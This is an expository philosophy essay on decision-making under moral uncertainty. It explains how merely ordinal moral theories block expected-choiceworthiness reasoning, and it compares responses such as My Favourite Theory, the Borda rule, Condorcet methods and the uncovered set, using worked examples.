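# Merely ordinal moral theories and decision-making under moral uncertainty

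## Why theories that only rank options block expected value, and the responses up to 2014

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew every relevant fact. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she has to spend the money before anyone settles that question.

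Most work on such cases borrows from the theory of choice under risk. A person has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each moral theory she takes seriously. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strongly that theory's reasons favour it, all things considered. Under the default rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), she multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in the theory, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Philosophers in this field call an option "appropriate", rather than "right", when it is the best one to choose given all of one's moral uncertainty.

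In *Normative Uncertainty*, the Oxford thesis from which much of the later book grew, MacAskill (2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Curing the man is worth 100 on both views. Curing the chimpanzees is worth 0 or 200. Splitting the vial almost cures the man (99) and half-cures each chimpanzee (50 apiece, if they count), so it is worth 99 or 199. The expected values are 100 for curing the man, 100 for curing the chimpanzees and 149 for splitting the vial. (The table in the thesis has a 0 where the description of the case implies 100 for the man's cure, apparently a slip, but splitting has the highest expected value either way.) Susan knows that splitting is not the best act on either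 view, yet it still seems sensible. Much of the appeal of MEC lies in cases like this one.

### What a bare ranking leaves out

Susan cannot compute her sum from a ranking alone. A merely ordinal theory ranks options, but the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning on the theory. If a set of numbers represents its ranking, any strictly increasing transformation of those numbers represents it equally well. A cardinal theory, also called an interval-scale theory, fixes the ratios between gaps. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the only scorings equivalent to a scoring CW are those of the form k·CW + c, with k positive.

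Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, and credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks them C, B, A. Both theories are merely ordinal. To apply MEC she has to put numbers on the places, and here are two ways of doing it:

| Scores for best, middle, worst | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 6 | 9 | 4 | B |
| 10, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | A |

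Both scorings fit both rankings. B overtakes A once the middle place is worth more than 6, and neither theory determines its value. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that, in general, infinitely many cardinal scorings fit any one ranking, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one over another.

A ranking gives some information about gaps. If A ranks above B and B above C, then the gap from A to C is at least as large as the gap from A to B on every admissible scoring, because the first gap contains the second. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, shows that two gaps are comparable when one contains the other, but not when they only partly overlap or sit end to end. The choice between A and B in the table depends on the gaps from A to B and from B to C, which sit end to end, so the ranking doesn't help with it.

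### How a theory earns an interval scale

Gap sizes usually come from a construction by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, which derives them from a ranking of lotteries. It can assign 10 to the best option, A, and 0 to the worst, C. If B for certain ranks level with a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, B's score is 10p. B gets 9 if p is 0.9, and 1 if p is 0.1. The two rows of the table are then no longer interchangeable, since they reflect different judgements about risk.

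MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a form of utilitarianism on which one should maximize expected wellbeing. If this theory counts saving one person for certain as equally good as a coin flip between saving nobody and saving two others, then the difference in value between saving none and saving one is the same as the difference between saving one and saving two.

The construction works only if the ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. The ranking must also be continuous, so that a suitable p always exists, and satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If these axioms hold, expected scores reproduce the entire ranking of lotteries, and the scores are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

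According to MacAskill, a theory can fail to provide a scale in two ways. It may not rank lotteries at all. This happens even within consequentialism, if a theory ranks acts by their actual results rather than their expected results, and he thinks the problem is worse for virtue ethics and for theories that focus on the agent's intentions. Or the theory may rank lotteries but violate the axioms. Theories built to match common sense risk this, because common sense violates the axioms too, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If getting nothing scores 0, the first preference requires that 0.11 times the score of one million exceed 0.10 times the score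 of five million, and the second requires the reverse. No scores satisfy both, so these preferences can't be used to construct a scale.

MacAskill and colleagues use Kant's ethics as their main example of a merely ordinal theory. On their reading, murder is less choiceworthy than lying, and lying is less choiceworthy than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to say even roughly whether the difference in choiceworthiness between murder and lying is larger than the difference between lying and failing to help. They add in a footnote that Kant's theory violates at least continuity. This would follow if no risk of murder, however small, were acceptable to avoid a lie. Continuity requires some probability at which lying for certain ranks equally with a lottery between failing to help and committing murder, and in that case no such probability would exist.

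The authors offer this reading as a plausible one of their own and cite no passage from Kant to support it. The continuity point also does not establish that Kant's theory is merely ordinal. A theory could place murder on a tier of its own, beyond any trade-off with lying, and still have definite gap sizes within each tier. Tarsney lists layered scales of this kind among the structures a moral theory might have. So the claim that Kant's theory is merely ordinal rests on the judgement that comparing those two steps makes no sense, which a Kantian could reasonably dispute.

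### Intertheoretic comparisons and the early verdicts

The problem of intertheoretic comparisons is a separate obstacle to MEC, and it arises even when every theory is cardinal. If both theories in the table really do have the scale 10, 1, 0, we can still double the scores on the theory that favours C, to 20, 2, 0, because an interval scale allows a change of unit. But the totals then become 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 8 for C, and C wins. To rule this out, we need to know how a gap on one theory compares with a gap on the other, and neither theory contains that information.

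MacAskill and colleagues ask whether killing one person to save fifty has higher stakes on a rights-based theory, which forbids it, or on utilitarianism, which requires it, and they find no intuitive answer. Similar theories are also hard to compare. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and MacAskill observes that it can be described equally well as utilitarianism with more concern for the worse off or with less concern for the better off. Each description implies a different exchange rate with utilitarianism.

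The early literature was mostly about this problem, and it was pessimistic. James Hudson wrote in 1989 that an agent cannot compare the units of value of different theories, and concluded: "Clearly this second-order hedging is impossible." Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argued that ethical systems differ so much in their conceptions of morality that comparing their degrees of support for an act is invalid, and that one should therefore act on the most defensible system. Jacob Ross wrote in 2006 that without such comparisons we would have no basis for choosing rationally among most of our options, which would mean "the near impotence of practical reason".

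Ross meant the remark that practical reason is impotent as a reductio, to show that theories must be comparable after all. But the argument works only if nothing else could guide choice when comparisons fail, and MacAskill denies this. He thinks Hudson, Gracely and Ross all overlook the possibility that different rules could apply depending on how much information a person's theories supply. This went against senior opinion. He reports that John Broome, one of his supervisors, called the problem "devastating" in conversation, and that Derek Parfit called it "fatal". MacAskill proposed instead to treat merely ordinal theories as voters and aggregate their rankings by the Borda rule.

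The idea of borrowing from voting theory was not entirely new: Tarsney cites a 2012 paper by Ittay Nissan-Rozen for aggregating theories' rankings by a voting method. The earlier literature also contained two simpler fallbacks that need no gap sizes:

- **My Favourite Theory:** an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible according to the theory in which one has the highest credence.
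- **My Favourite Option:** an option is appropriate if and only if no other option is more likely to be permissible.

Either rule selects A in the example above because of the 0.6 credence, however the places in the rankings are scored. Gracely's advice amounts to My Favourite Theory. The most careful defence of that rule is a 2014 article by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, which refines it to handle ties in credence and cases where the favourite theory permits everything.

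My Favourite Theory depends awkwardly on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, and then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, with credence 0.3 in each. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, though she is no less confident in the utilitarian verdict. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two versions count as one theory if and only if one is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 forms of prioritarianism that diverge only in rare cases. On the repaired rule she must follow utilitarianism, even though 98% of her credence is in prioritarianism. This result seems to me too dependent on how theories are counted to accept.

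My Favourite Option avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of the 98 forms whenever they agree. But both rules ignore stakes. In Susan's case, they permit her to give the whole vial to either the man or the chimpanzees, but not to split it between them. MacAskill concedes that this objection does not apply when every theory is merely ordinal, because such theories have no stakes.

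### Attempts to deny the problem

Perhaps nobody should have any credence in a merely ordinal theory. Someone who thinks a coherent ranking of lotteries must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms could argue that it is rational to have credence only in theories that satisfy them. Every remaining theory would then have an interval scale. Tarsney knows of nobody who defends this view outright but finds it implicit in Ross and in Andrew Sepielli, whose 2010 dissertation defended maximizing expected value under moral uncertainty. He replies that philosophers have argued over the axioms so long and so vigorously that it is hard to treat doubt about them as proof of irrationality. That seems right, and the view would also rule out credence in a consequentialism that ranks acts by their actual results, which may be mistaken but is hardly irrational to hold. Even if the view succeeded, the problem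 of intertheoretic comparisons would remain.

A weaker variant lets people keep their credence in such theories but requires them to disregard it when they decide. Tarsney finds this less plausible and knows of no one who defends it either.

Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives a more direct reason for doubt. She calls comparing cardinal theories "easy", in the sense that several promising solutions exist, and combining cardinal with merely ordinal theories "hard". Consider three options: donating $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, donating $4,999, and bombing a school. A merely ordinal theory can rank them in that order, but it cannot represent the smaller donation as a little worse than the larger one and the bombing as a lot worse than either. Carr finds this absurd and suspects that it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence.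 Baccelli's point about nested gaps weakens her argument only a little. The ranking does imply that the bombing falls further below the $5,000 donation than the $4,999 donation does, but not that it falls much further.

Carr's solution, which does not depend on this doubt, is to represent a theory by a set of scorings and attribute to the theory only what all of them agree on. She compares this to stating Chile's latitude, which is accurately given as a range rather than a single number. At one extreme are fully cardinal theories, whose scorings differ only in zero point and unit, and at the other are merely ordinal theories, whose scorings share only the order of the options. She thinks most real moral theories lie in between. One can then make decisions with rules from the literature on imprecise probabilities, such as permitting any option that has the highest expected score on at least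 one scoring.

Carr takes seriously the puzzle of which scoring of one theory goes with which scoring of the other when two such theories are combined. In her toy case, a person divides her credence equally between two theories, each with two scorings. Under one way of pairing the scorings, option A's expected score is 4.5 to option B's 1 in the first pair, and 0 to 2 in the second. B is permissible because it scores higher in one pair. Under the other way, A leads by 2.5 to 1.5 and by 2 to 1.5, so B is impermissible. It is hard to see what in morality could settle the pairing. Carr's preferred solution is to assign credence not to whole theories but to local hypotheses about the options themselves, such as that an act is acceptable or that it is monstrous, on a scale stipulated in advance. She describes the improvement as conceptual rather than technical.

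If the theories really are merely ordinal, this approach permits all three options in the 0.6 and 0.4 example. The set of scorings includes 10, 9, 0, on which B wins, and 10, 1, 0, on which A wins. Since Carr treats comparisons between such theories as maximally indeterminate, it also includes the version with one theory's scores doubled, on which C wins. All three options would still be permissible if the credences were 0.99 and 0.01, because some scorings make the less likely theory's scores large enough to compensate. Rules based on the lowest or highest expected score do no better, since the scores have no bounds.

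Carr admits that for merely ordinal theories, the usable rules forbid only weakly dominated options, where some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. She says that if this seems too permissive, either the decision rule is wrong or the theories were not merely ordinal, and she suspects the problem will often be the theories. The school bombing example is persuasive about a theory that cannot distinguish a missing dollar from a massacre, but less so about someone who ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help, and who sincerely sees no sense in asking which gap is larger. Carr's framework represents that person's moral views accurately but makes almost no use of how confident the person is in each of them.

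## MacAskill's voting proposal of 2016 and the case for the Borda rule

Like a merely ordinal theory, a ranked ballot shows that a voter prefers one candidate to another but not how strongly, and election officials can't compare the strength of different voters' preferences. MacAskill based his proposal on this similarity in the 2014 thesis. He published it in *Mind* in 2016 as "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem", and chapter 3 of the 2020 book is based on that article. He treats each moral theory as a voter, its ranking of the options as a ballot, and the person's credence in the theory as the number of votes the ballot carries. A rule for acting under moral uncertainty is then a voting rule that ranks the options by appropriateness.

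Treating moral theories as voters is attractive because voting theorists have spent decades proving which rules satisfy which conditions, and some of those proofs may transfer. MacAskill and colleagues note two differences. Citizens usually have one vote each, while credences in theories vary, so weighted voting is the closer comparison. More seriously, voting theorists generally assume that every voter supplies the same kind of information, but a morally uncertain person may have some credence in a cardinal theory and some in a theory that only ranks options. MacAskill and colleagues postpone this mixed case and first assume that every theory is merely ordinal.

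### The Borda rule and the judge

The first case is about Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. If she acquits him, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can convict him (A), call a retrial (B), which will probably lead to his acquittal in calmer conditions, or acquit him now (C). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options, from best to worst, A, B, C, 34% in a version of common-sense morality that ranks them B, C, A, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks them C, B, A.

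Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, because these rules consider only the top option in each ranking. MacAskill and colleagues think she should call the retrial, since it is almost as likely as conviction to be the best option and she is certain that it is at least second best.

The Borda rule, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. On each theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Multiply by the credence in each theory, add up, and choose the option with the highest total. Subtracting the options above matters only when a theory has ties. It makes every theory's scores add up to zero, so that a theory with many ties has no less voting power than one with none. Without ties, counting the options below gives the same order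 and is easier to follow:

- A: 35 × 2 = 70
- B: 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134
- C: 34 × 1 + 31 × 2 = 96

So Julia should call the retrial. The case is persuasive, though perhaps partly because of the story rather than the rankings. A merely ordinal theory ranks options without specifying how close they are, but readers know how bad it is to have a riot or convict an innocent man, and they can hardly help judging that a retrial is *nearly* as good as an acquittal on the deontological theory.

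### Majority winners

Most specialists in voting theory favour a different family of rules, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet and compare the options two at a time. One option beats another if the person thinks it more likely to be the more choiceworthy of the two, and an option that beats all the others is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method is any rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In Julia's case, retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so every Condorcet method selects retrial, as the Borda rule does. Her case is therefore evidence against the favourite rules, but it doesn't support the Borda rule over Condorcet methods.

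Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In the second case, Hiring Decision, a manager named Jason has three applicants: A, a single mother with no other job prospects; B, the best qualified, from a privileged background; and C, a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in a non-consequentialist view that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%, so each applicant loses to one of the others.

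Condorcet methods differ in how they break such circles. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A and B each lose one comparison by 40 points, while C loses one by only 20, so C wins. The Borda rule also selects C, with a score of 110 against 100 for A and 90 for B. MacAskill and colleagues consider C obviously right, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the ranking with the most credence should prevail. But My Favourite Theory also selects C, so this case doesn't distinguish between any of the rules under discussion.

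The Borda rule does not always select the Condorcet winner. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory that ranks A, B, C and 49% in one that ranks B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 51 to 49. The Borda rule selects B, by 149 points to A's 102, because B is never ranked below second, while the second theory ranks A last. MacAskill compares two tennis players in a round-robin tournament. One wins every match, but always in a final-set tiebreak. The other loses to her by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. He admits that it isn't obvious who has the better claim, and concludes only that failing to elect Condorcet winners does not rule a method out.

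One common argument for Condorcet methods is that they give voters few chances to gain by misreporting their preferences. MacAskill gives this argument no weight here, because theories don't lie about their rankings, "whatever that would mean", and the person casting the ballots already knows what each theory implies. That seems right, and for the same reason we can set aside a standard complaint about the Borda count, that a voter in an election can help her favourite by insincerely putting its main rival last.

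The authors quickly dismiss two other popular voting systems. Range voting, in which voters grade the candidates, requires the sizes of the gaps between options, which merely ordinal theories don't provide. Instant-runoff voting has what they regard as a devastating flaw, since an option can lose because it moved up in someone's ranking.

### What happens when credences change

A person's credences can change whenever she hears a good argument, whereas an electorate is usually fixed by polling day. MacAskill therefore proposes a condition called Updating Consistency. Suppose A is more appropriate than B, and some theory ranks A above B. If the person then raises her credence in that theory and lowers her other credences in proportion, A must still be more appropriate than B. For merely ordinal theories, appropriateness can depend only on how the theories rank the options and how much credence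 each theory has. It would be perverse if more credence in a theory led to a result that was worse according to that theory.

Condorcet methods can produce exactly that, as the third case shows. Jane, a military commander, has to get aid to a town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), which kills ten civilians but saves every soldier on both sides. She can bomb a munitions factory (B), which kills ten engineers and leaves 90 of the 100 soldiers on each side alive. She can go in moderately armed (C), which leaves 75 on each side alive. Or she can go in heavily armed (D), which leaves 95 of her own soldiers alive and none of the enemy's. She divides her credence among five theories, and then an argument persuades her to increase her credence in the fifth.

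| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The next table gives each option's worst defeat, which the Simpson–Kramer method minimizes, and its Borda total. The figures are in sixteenths before the change and twentieths after it. An option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it.

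| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst defeat, before | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | D |
| Worst defeat, after | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | B |
| Borda total, before | 27 | 26 | 19 | 24 | A |
| Borda total, after | 27 | 30 | 31 | 32 | D |

On the Simpson–Kramer method, Jane should go in heavily armed before she hears the argument and bomb the factory afterwards. Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism ranks bombing the factory below going in heavily armed, so becoming more confident in this theory has moved her to an option it ranks lower. This happens because the extra credence supports C over D, which deepens D's worst defeat, and B over A, which shrinks B's worst defeat. The theory favours C, but C still loses to B and so does not win. Two more refined Condorcet methods, the Schulze method and Ranked Pairs, give the same two answers.

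The Borda winner changes from A, which thoroughgoing non-consequentialism ranks last, to D, which that theory ranks second. (The book prints the updated scores as 27, 29, 28 and 30 because the theory is weighted by 4, although the stated credences require 5. Correcting this puts C ahead of B but doesn't change the winner.) The contrast with the Simpson–Kramer rule is clearer if credence in the theory rises gradually from zero while the other credences keep their proportions. The Borda winner changes from A to B at about 12%, from B to D at about 17%, and from D to C at about 29%, moving up one place in the theory's ranking each time. The Simpson–Kramer winner changes from D to B at about 12% and then to C at about 29%, moving down one place in that ranking and then up two.

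The Borda rule can't fail in this way, because raising credence in a theory makes each option's new total a weighted average of its old total and its score on that theory. If A had a higher total than B, and the theory also ranks A above B, then A scores higher in both parts of the average, so its new total is higher too. The same argument works for any scoring rule, meaning any rule that awards fixed points for each place in a ranking, never more for a lower place, and adds them up.

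No Condorcet method guarantees this in general. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox*, proved that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters, every Condorcet method will sometimes give a voter a better result if she does not vote. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) reports that later work cut the number of voters to twelve, and that twelve is the minimum. Since credences can be divided as finely as one likes, the number of voters hardly matters for moral uncertainty, but the number of options does. Moulin also showed that some Condorcet methods avoid the paradox with three or fewer candidates. With three options, the Simpson–Kramer method satisfies Updating Consistency in full, so the condition gives Julia and Jason no reason to prefer the Borda rule to Simpson–Kramer.

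### From Updating Consistency to equal steps

MacAskill and colleagues say that, among the commonly discussed and plausible voting systems, only scoring rules satisfy the voting version of Updating Consistency. The qualification matters because My Favourite Theory, which is not a scoring rule, also satisfies the condition, since more credence in a theory either leaves the favourite unchanged or makes that theory the favourite. This step of the argument needs a different condition, which voting theorists call reinforcement or consistency. It requires that if two separate electorates would each choose a candidate, the combined electorate chooses that candidate too. The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that any rule satisfying reinforcement is a scoring rule, provided it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike and can handle any set of ballots. In 1978 he and Arthur Levenglick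 proved that no Condorcet method satisfies reinforcement.

Reinforcement applies naturally to someone who expects to change her mind. Suppose Jason will attend a debate that is equally likely to leave him with the credences of Hiring Decision or with 55% credence in the ranking C, B, A and 45% in B, C, A. The Simpson–Kramer method selects C in both cases. If his present credences equal the expected value of his future ones, they are the average of the two: 15% for A, B, C; 37.5% for B, C, A; 20% for C, A, B; and 27.5% for C, B, A. On those credences B beats C by 52.5 to 47.5 and beats A by 65 to 35. Every Condorcet method therefore selects B today, although the Simpson–Kramer method would select C after the debate, whatever the outcome. The Borda rule selects C both before and after the debate. This looks like a better argument against Condorcet methods than the one from Updating Consistency,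 because it applies to choices among three options.

My Favourite Theory has the same defect. Suppose the debate will leave Jason with 40% credence in one of two theories that favour A, with an equal chance of it being either one, and 30% in each of two theories that favour B. My Favourite Theory will then select A whichever way the debate goes. But before the debate, his credence is only 20% in each theory that favours A and 30% in each that favours B, so it selects B.

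My Favourite Option is one of many scoring rules. It gives one point for first place and none for any other. MacAskill and colleagues suggest requiring that each place score strictly more than the next, which excludes My Favourite Option. To single out the Borda rule, they add a condition called Cancellation. Under this condition, all options are equally appropriate if, for every pair of options, the person thinks each is as likely as the other to be the more choiceworthy. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies the voting version of Cancellation.

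The proof is short for three options. If credence is split equally between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair of options is evenly balanced, so Cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each receive the average of the points for first and last place, while B receives the points for second, so second place must be worth exactly halfway between first and last. In the earlier example, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in those two rankings, equally spaced scores of 2, 1 and 0 give A 1.2, B 1 and C 0.8, so A wins. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 would have selected B.

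The three-way tie is the weak point, because someone might well prefer B, which is certain not to be the worst option, to a gamble between the best and the worst. The authors reply that this preference would be the ordinal counterpart of risk aversion. They have already argued for risk neutrality as the default when theories are cardinal and comparable, and they see no reason to drop it for ordinal theories.

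The reply assumes not only risk neutrality but also that B lies midway between the best and worst options. Only then is a risk-neutral person indifferent between B and an even gamble on the other two. She should choose B if it lies close to the best and avoid it if it lies close to the worst, but a merely ordinal theory doesn't specify where between them it lies. A more direct defence of Cancellation is that when every pairwise comparison is balanced, nothing is left to favour one option over another. But a person drawn to B would say that its steadiness still favours it, and the appeal to risk neutrality doesn't show that she is wrong.

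### Maskin's derivation

The economist Eric Maskin reached the Borda rule by a different argument. He starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, according to which no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy four seemingly modest conditions together. Nearly all voting methods violate the condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that society's ranking of two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two.

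Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strong. Suppose 45% of voters rank A, C, B and 55% rank B, A, C. The Borda count puts A ahead of B by 145 to 110. If the 45% move C to the bottom and rank A, B, C instead, B leads A by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed how they rank A relative to B. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal, but Maskin thinks it is reasonable, because C's position is evidence of how strongly the 45% prefer A to B. He shows that an observer with no prior information to distinguish the candidates should expect a voter's preference between two of them to be stronger when the voter ranks a third in between.

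His weaker condition therefore lets the social ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks them and how many others she places between them. This still excludes instant-runoff voting and plurality voting, the electoral counterpart of My Favourite Option. The other requirements are mild. The method must work for any rankings, treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, respond positively when a candidate gains support, and vary continuously. And if separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top candidate must also come top when the groups combine. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method that meets all these conditions.

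Most of the premises still hold when theories take the place of voters. The requirement to treat voters alike can be met even if theories have different credences, although Maskin notes that it fails for shareholders whose votes depend on the size of their stakes. His model has a continuous population in which only the share of voters behind each ranking matters, so a theory with 30% credence can stand for 30% of the population. Ties are a little harder to handle, because Maskin assumes that no voter is ever indifferent, whereas moral theories often rank options equally. He conjectures that the result extends to ties, and reports that this has been proved for three candidates.

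The rationale for the weaker condition applies less well to merely ordinal theories. Voters have strengths of preference that their ballots don't record, and C's position is some evidence of them. A merely ordinal theory has no such strengths for C's position to indicate. Maskin's argument therefore suits a person who suspects that her theories have gap sizes she doesn't know. It gives much less support to the Borda rule for someone who thinks, as MacAskill and colleagues do about Kant's theory, that there are no such sizes.

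Hiring Decision escapes this difficulty. When all the rankings are rotations of one another, as Jason's are, Maskin's condition coincides with Arrow's original one, so no appeal to hidden strengths is needed. If Jason had a third of his credence in each ranking, symmetry would force a tie among all three applicants. Two of the three rankings put A above B, so A and B would be tied with two-thirds of his credence favouring A. By Arrow's condition, nothing else about the rankings affects that comparison, so A ranks above B exactly when more than two-thirds of his credence favours A. Jason's credence in A over B is 70%, so A ranks above B. The same threshold applies to the other pairs. C ranks above A, also at 70%, and C ranks above B because only 60% of his credence favours B. The order is therefore C, A, B, as the Borda scores of 110, 100 and 90 implied.

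## Repairs, objections and rival rules, 2019 to 2026

The Borda rule scores an option by counting other options, so its verdicts can depend on what counts as one option. Graham Oddie made this point with a trolley case, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss. Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing (A), flip a switch so that the train kills one person on another track instead (B), or push a large man in front of the train, which kills him and saves the five (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options B, C, A from best to worst. She has 30% in a simple Kantianism, which ranks A first and B and C tied for second, and 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks them A, B, C.

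The Borda totals are 40 for A, 50 for B and −90 for C, so under the Borda rule Sophie should flip the switch. Suppose the switch can go left or right, with the same result either way. Each way of flipping it still scores 50, but A rises to 60 and C falls to −160. A now has the highest total, so adding a second way to flip the switch changes what Sophie should do from flipping it to letting five people die.

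### Giving options a size

The proposed repair gives each option a size. The sizes add up to 1, and when an option is divided, its parts share its size. Mathematicians call such an assignment a measure. An option's Borda score on a theory is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If A, B and C each have size 1/3, B beats A by 16⅔ to 13⅓, and dividing B into two halves of size 1/6 changes neither figure. The measure also keeps scores finite when a person has infinitely many options.

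MacAskill and colleagues remark that their argument would work just as well with unequal sizes. That is true of the point about splitting, but the winner does depend on the sizes. Let c be the size of pushing the man. On utilitarianism B leads A by 1 + c, because pushing lies between them. On simple Kantianism A leads B by 1, and on sophisticated Kantianism, where pushing lies below both, A leads by 1 − c. B therefore wins only if

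0.4(1 + c) > 0.3 + 0.3(1 − c),

which means that c must exceed 2/7, or about 0.286. A size of 1/3 only just clears that bar.

One way to assign the sizes is to count every physically distinct way of acting equally. If there are two ways to flip the switch and one way to push, pushing has size 1/4, which is below the 2/7 threshold, and Sophie should do nothing. If there is one way to flip and two ways to push, pushing has size 1/2, which is above the threshold, and she should flip the switch. Whether five people die therefore depends on how many ways she could push the man, even though she won't push him in either case. Tarsney has objected since 2019 that it is extremely difficult to define a principled, general measure without "wildly implausible practical conclusions", and this example shows how easily they arise. Condorcet methods don't need a measure here, because A beats every alternative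 by 60 to 40 however finely one divides the option of flipping the switch.

### Removing an option

The Borda rule's choice also depends on which options are available. In Hiring Decision, it selected applicant C. If applicant A withdraws, it selects B, because the virtue theory and the non-consequentialist view, which together have 60% of Jason's credence, both rank B above C. This violates Contraction Consistency, which requires the most appropriate options to stay the same when other options are removed.

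The Simpson–Kramer method and My Favourite Option also switch from C to B. Any rule that picks only C from the three options, and picks the option with more credence behind it when only two remain, must also switch. My Favourite Theory chooses C throughout.

One way to avoid this problem is to compute scores over all conceivable options, which MacAskill and colleagues call the broad version of the rule. The ranking of B and C would then stay the same no matter who withdrew. They prefer the narrow version, which scores only the available options, partly because people can use it, whereas nobody knows what share of all conceivable acts ranks below hiring a given applicant. They are not confident in this view and think it would be reasonable to use the broad version instead.

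MacAskill and colleagues also consider why anyone would want Contraction Consistency. One reason is tactical voting, which they have already set aside for theories. Another is the money pump. Suppose that, between pairs of applicants, Jason prefers A to B, C to A, and B to C. Starting with B, he would pay a little to switch to A, a little more for C, and a little more to return to B. He would then have B again, but would have made three payments. MacAskill and colleagues think such arguments are dubious and cite a 2017 paper by Arif Ahmed, who argues that people with cyclic preferences can avoid the loss. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) answers that a very minimal form of backward induction, or reasoning from the last choice to the first, is enough to rebut Ahmed's defence.

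### Whether the scores are cardinal values in disguise

A different objection is that the Borda rule never deals with merely ordinal theories. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, asks why an option ranked third from last should earn exactly twice as many points as one ranked second from last if the ranking reflects no cardinal information. He agrees with Maskin that rank can be rough evidence of a voter's strength of preference, but concludes that the rule is arbitrary for merely ordinal theories unless they have hidden cardinal values.

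MacAskill and colleagues deny that Borda scores represent choiceworthiness. They write that claiming otherwise would be "to pretend that ordinal theories are really cardinal". The scores are part of the procedure for combining theories, and the argument for that procedure relies on conditions such as Updating Consistency and Cancellation.

Tarsney later softened his charge of arbitrariness, admitting in *Vive la Différence?* that it is "hard to make stick". A defender needs only some adequate reason for equal steps, such as the fact that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that never selects a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every pairwise comparison. But he still thinks that the rule's sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives makes sense only if the scores stand in for hidden cardinal information. That seems right about the trolley case. If the scores estimated real gaps, evidence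 about those gaps could help to settle what size to assign to pushing the man. Otherwise, it is hard to see what could make 1/3 a better answer than 1/4.

Voting theorists disagree along similar lines. According to Nehring's *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), the Borda school infers intensity of preference from rank but faces severe reliability problems, while the Condorcet school relies on pairwise majorities and may use too little information.

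### The uncovered set

In 2019, Tarsney leaned towards Condorcet's approach and proposed the McKelvey uncovered set, which uses only the direction of each pairwise majority. On the usual definition, option A covers option B if A beats B, A beats everything B beats, and every option that beats A also beats B. A person may choose any option that no other option covers.

In the judge's case, retrial beats both alternatives and therefore covers them, so the uncovered set contains only retrial. In Hiring Decision, the majorities form a cycle, so no candidate covers another and Jason may hire any of the three.

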